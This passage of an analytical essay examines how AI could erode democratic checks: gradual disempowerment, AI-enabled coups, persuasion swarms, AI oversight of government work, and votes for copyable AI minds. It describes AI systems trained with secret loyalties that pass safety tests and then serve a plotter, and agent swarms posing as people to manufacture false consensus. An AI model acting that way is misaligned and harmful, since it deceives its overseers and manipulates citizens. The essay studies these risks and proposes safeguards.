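4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
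5. Problems spread between systems. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing policy.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues draw their main historical evidence about states from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less responsive to the public and can use their wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. They also cite research that links public schooling and wider political rights to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers.

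Competition would push governments to automate even if they saw the danger, because a state that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that didn't. Sharing out the gains from AI could also backfire, because a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income no longer depends for revenue on the people who rely on it for their living.

Step 3 is the most debatable. A government can stop needing people without weakening their votes, since a vote helps to remove a minister whether or not the voter pays tax. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so revenue from elsewhere doesn't have to undermine elections where institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army. No government has yet stopped needing people in all these roles at once, so the effect of that is untested.

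*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a third of a government's work, they would keep considerable leverage, particularly if that third included essential work.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more tempting it is to evade. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control.

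### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Elections constrain a government only if officials and soldiers accept the results. A president who loses but refuses to leave needs people to suppress the count, arrest opponents and hold the streets. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), argues that AI could remove the need for their help in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of government.
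- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train systems to serve that person while appearing to serve the state. The systems could pass safety tests and act on their real loyalty after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, cyberattacks or weapons design until nobody could resist them.

A large staff can give protection because the more people an unlawful plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. If the plan needs $n$ people and each independently has a chance $r$ of doing so, the chance that nobody does is $(1-r)^n$. The table assumes that $r$ is only 1%.

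| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what others do. A coup can collapse after a few refusals or gather support quickly once it seems likely to succeed. A single refusal also may not stop a coup. The figures therefore exaggerate how much a large staff protects a country, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

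If copies of one model replaced 950 of the 1,000 people, they would mostly obey or refuse together, so there would no longer be 950 separate chances of refusal. This could make a coup harder if developers had reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, because the plotters would face 950 refusals at once. But none of the copies would refuse if developers had trained the model to obey the president. The people who train and instruct the model would hold much of the power that used to be spread among officials.

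*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A small staff could do much of the auditing, since each model mostly needs auditing only once. Deciding when an agent should refuse orders is harder. In a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and an agent that chose between them would be using power nobody had voted to give it.

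### What a smaller, older population adds

A smaller population changes leverage only modestly. In the example, halving the staff from 1,000 to 500 raises the chance that nobody refuses from almost nothing to 0.7%, while replacing 95% of the original staff with agents raises it to 61%. A country with half as many people would also have half as many opponents for the plotters to control. And if workers become scarce, each has more bargaining power unless agents can do their jobs.

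Shortages could still give governments an acceptable reason to automate the jobs where refusing orders matters most. South Korean defence planners want unmanned systems because there will be too few recruits, not because they want soldiers who can't disobey. Even so, the army would have fewer people who could refuse an order.

Population ageing affects who has leverage over government more than population decline does. About 85% of the world's adults are now under 65. In Spears and colleagues' scenario with 1.2 children per woman and very long lives, only about 40% would be. If people still retired at about that age, most voters would depend on pensions and have no labour to withhold. A government with few workers to tax would also have a strong reason to fund those pensions from AI profits, which would make it more like a rentier state.

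Democratic governments find it very hard to cut pensions, even though pensioners rarely strike or serve in the army and many receive more from the state than they pay in. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work the government doesn't need. The evidence is imperfect, because pensioners' children are among the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation the government still depends on.

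### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy as one measure of human influence. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

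The fall fits with an economy that is depending less on human work, but it is weak evidence of that. The figure leaves out what self-employed people earn. Kulveit and colleagues give a labour share of about 60% for the past century, but they use a different measure, so the gap between 60% and 49.6% doesn't show how far labour's share has fallen.

Gross income also includes the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out. Suppose an economy has a gross income of 100, of which 50 goes to employees and 15 replaces old equipment. If companies buy so many short-lived AI chips that replacement costs rise to 20 and gross income rises to 105, employees' share of gross income falls from 50% to 47.6%. Their share of the income left after replacement costs stays at 58.8%.

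Income is a poor measure of leverage. Air traffic controllers receive a tiny share of national income but can ground every flight. A better measure would be the share of a government's work that would stop if its human staff refused to do it, but no country publishes this figure. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how complex legislation has become and how much courts and security forces rely on AI.

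### AI swarms and public debate

Votes are less useful if voters are badly misled about the issues or about what other people think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about swarms of AI agents that pose as people online. These agents keep lasting identities and memories, and they pursue a common goal while varying what they write. They adapt to people's responses and can work on several platforms with little supervision. One operator could run thousands of these fake people.

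A swarm's most distinctive danger is false consensus. People often change their opinions because others seem to agree, so a thousand apparently unconnected accounts could be more persuasive than one very good argument. A swarm could also make people's judgements less independent. If $n$ people's errors all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging their judgements is only as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

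$$n_{\text{independent}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.1 between their judgments, the effective number of independent judgments is about ten. If the swarm pushes everyone in the same direction, the average judgment will also be biased.

A fixed number of fake accounts would make up more of the conversation in a smaller population. If 90,000 people post about politics in a country and a swarm adds 10,000 accounts, 10% of the accounts are fake. Halving the number of people raises this to 18%, while running ten times as many fake accounts with the original 90,000 people raises it to 53%.

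Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possible but not established. In Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits of such human-run campaigns, but the 2016 operation shows that posting a lot doesn't guarantee influence.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

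A field experiment found much less influence when the persuasion was covert. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes 3,160 people randomly assigned to one of three groups:

| Group | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Used an ordinary chatbot | Comparison group |
| Used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy when it came up | 1 percentage point |
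| Used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had a large effect, but people first have to agree to have one. Kalla therefore concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracies. About 30,000 agents could supply the 5 million hours needed for ten-minute conversations with 30 million voters in a week, but the campaign would still have to find 30 million people willing to talk. Human attention is scarce for persuaders as well as overseers, and adding agents doesn't increase it.

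Even the one-point shift could decide an election, but only a very close one. If a fifth of voters used the same chatbot and it moved their support one point towards the same candidate, that candidate would gain 0.2 points overall. The experiment tested only one chatbot on one policy, so it provides little evidence about swarms that imitate a crowd.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to real politics, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. A successful covert campaign might leave little evidence, but ordinary political campaigns would have good reason to use AI openly if it won votes easily.

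How an AI system changes people's minds also matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Voters lose some control when a swarm of AI agents changes their votes by pretending to be their neighbours, but not when a chatbot changes them with accurate information.

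Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for accounts that act together suspiciously, so that nobody has to rule on whether each post is true. Platforms could also label likely swarm accounts and let users hide them. But swarms can learn to imitate grassroots movements, and platforms may profit from the activity that fake accounts generate. Legal requirements would help counter that incentive, though a government could abuse them to punish platforms that carry criticism.

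### Can a few people control a large government?

Small populations can govern themselves well, and there is no reason to think that democracy needs billions of citizens. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, has a parliament, courts and competitive elections. If the world's population fell by 95%, about 410 million people would remain, more than the United States has now.

Small groups of officials have also long directed very large organisations. In the United States, roughly 4,000 political appointees lead about 2 million civilian federal employees, or around 500 each. Appointees set priorities, rely on managers and look into problems they learn of, without reviewing everything their employees do. They could oversee agents in much the same way.

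The comparison leaves out much of what keeps the 2 million employees under control. They know the law, check one another's work and sometimes complain to a court, Congress or a newspaper. If agents replaced all of them, the 4,000 appointees might direct the government just as easily, but fewer people would be there to notice and report it when the appointees themselves broke the law.

AI could make up for part of that loss by helping citizens and legislators scrutinise the government. Suppose a ministry sends parliament a 2,000-page bill two days before a vote. Reading it once would take a person almost 42 hours, at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute. Within minutes, an agent could list every clause that affects disability pensions, and a legislator's staff could check those clauses against the text. Citizens could do the same with a town budget. Schroeder and colleagues note that openly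 disclosed AI tools could also help people who lack time or struggle with the language take part in politics.

To check ministries' work with their own AI agents, legislators would need access to the government's records, including the instructions that ministries give their agents. They would also need a model that the ministries neither control nor use, because a model that drafted a bill might overlook its own mistakes when reviewing it. Someone must also have the authority to act on what the legislators' agents find, since even a complete list of illegal decisions is useless if no court will hear the case.

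The opposing case gives strong reason to doubt that a population will lose control of government just because it is smaller, but weaker reason to doubt that replacing officials with AI agents removes a check on those in power. AI tools for citizens could make up for some of that loss, but only while the government obeys courts and elections.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should let AI systems much more intelligent than themselves make important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once the cars are clearly safer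 than human drivers.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

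Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, although not everyone who expects one welcomes it.

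*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's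 post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for a ministry. Deciding one person's claim for a disability benefit is a task, but deciding 10 million claims is a large part of governing. If agents interpreted "unable to work" slightly more strictly and rejected an extra 1%, 100,000 people would lose their benefits even though no minister or parliament had changed the policy. People could keep control by setting the rule, publishing rejection rates and letting claimants appeal to a person, but a promise that AI will only complete tasks doesn't guarantee any of these safeguards.

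The public statements also don't address the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which a handover could happen without anyone favouring it. Each ministry could automate one job after another for sensible reasons until nobody understood how the government worked as a whole. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The uses for which companies refuse to sell AI would be better evidence of their commitment to human control than what their leaders say about free will.

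### Should AI systems have votes?

One person, one vote works partly because nobody can create voters quickly, since children take years to reach voting age. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if some AI systems were minds with a moral claim to equal treatment. Such minds could quickly outnumber people, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over taxes and property.

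In the highest estimate for 2027, the United States would have about 1.4 billion agents running an efficient model. If each had a vote, they would cast 80% of the votes even if all 342 million people in the country voted too. Nothing suggests that these agents deserve votes, but if agents could vote, copying them could quickly overwhelm an electorate.

Copying would also let people buy elections. At about $9 an hour, near the low end of current prices for a frontier agent, running a million copies for one hour would cost $9 million. In a country with a million human voters, those copies could cast as many votes as all the humans combined. The buyer would choose a model that already supported their preferred candidate and could delete the copies after the vote.

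Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

| Remedy | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share the vote | A mind that makes copies divides its vote among them | Someone has to decide which minds are copies |
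| Limit copying | Creators need a permit, or must post a bond to cover the new minds' needs | Officials may have to monitor private computers |
| Restrict illegal copies | Minds from illegal mass copying get less political power | Identical minds have different rights |
| Privilege for humans | Human rights and property have special protection | It may be unjust to minds with an equal claim |

If copies must share one vote, a mind can't gain votes by copying itself. If it makes 99 copies, each of the 100 has a hundredth of a vote. But a company could train 100 slightly different models and claim that each was a new mind. Copies could also develop different memories and goals over time, which would make sharing a vote less fair. The rule would probably need to limit the creation of new minds as well as the copying of old ones.

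Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve people's rights. Those minds could help maintain the arrangement even after they outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the objection that the minds' consent would be worth little if their creators had designed them to give it. They compare the idea to parents genetically engineering their children to have particular attitudes, which many people would reject.

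The argument for giving AI systems some political standing is based on fairness. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. People have often excluded groups from politics for reasons that now seem plainly wrong. If some AI systems can suffer, laws written entirely by people might ignore their interests, as laws have often neglected those of animals.

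But it isn't clear that present AI systems are conscious to any degree, as Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge. Even if some were, their political preferences could come from the company that trained them, so giving such systems the vote might in effect give the company a million votes. Powerful people could also create voters by copying minds. *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copyable minds, includes the complaint that democracy already encourages such people to manufacture consent.

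Some critics think the approach relies too heavily on human examples. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that the proposals adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds that may not fit its basic concepts. For instance, if a thousand copies can merge their memories at the end of a day, it is unclear whether they are one voter or a thousand.

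Children have full moral status without having a vote, and the law protects them through guardians, courts and inspectors. A country could protect AI systems in similar ways if it found good evidence that they had interests of their own. Waiting to give them votes would wrong some of them if they already deserve more, but giving them votes too early may be much harder to correct, because once AI systems that can be copied hold most of the votes, people can't take those votes back without the systems' agreement.
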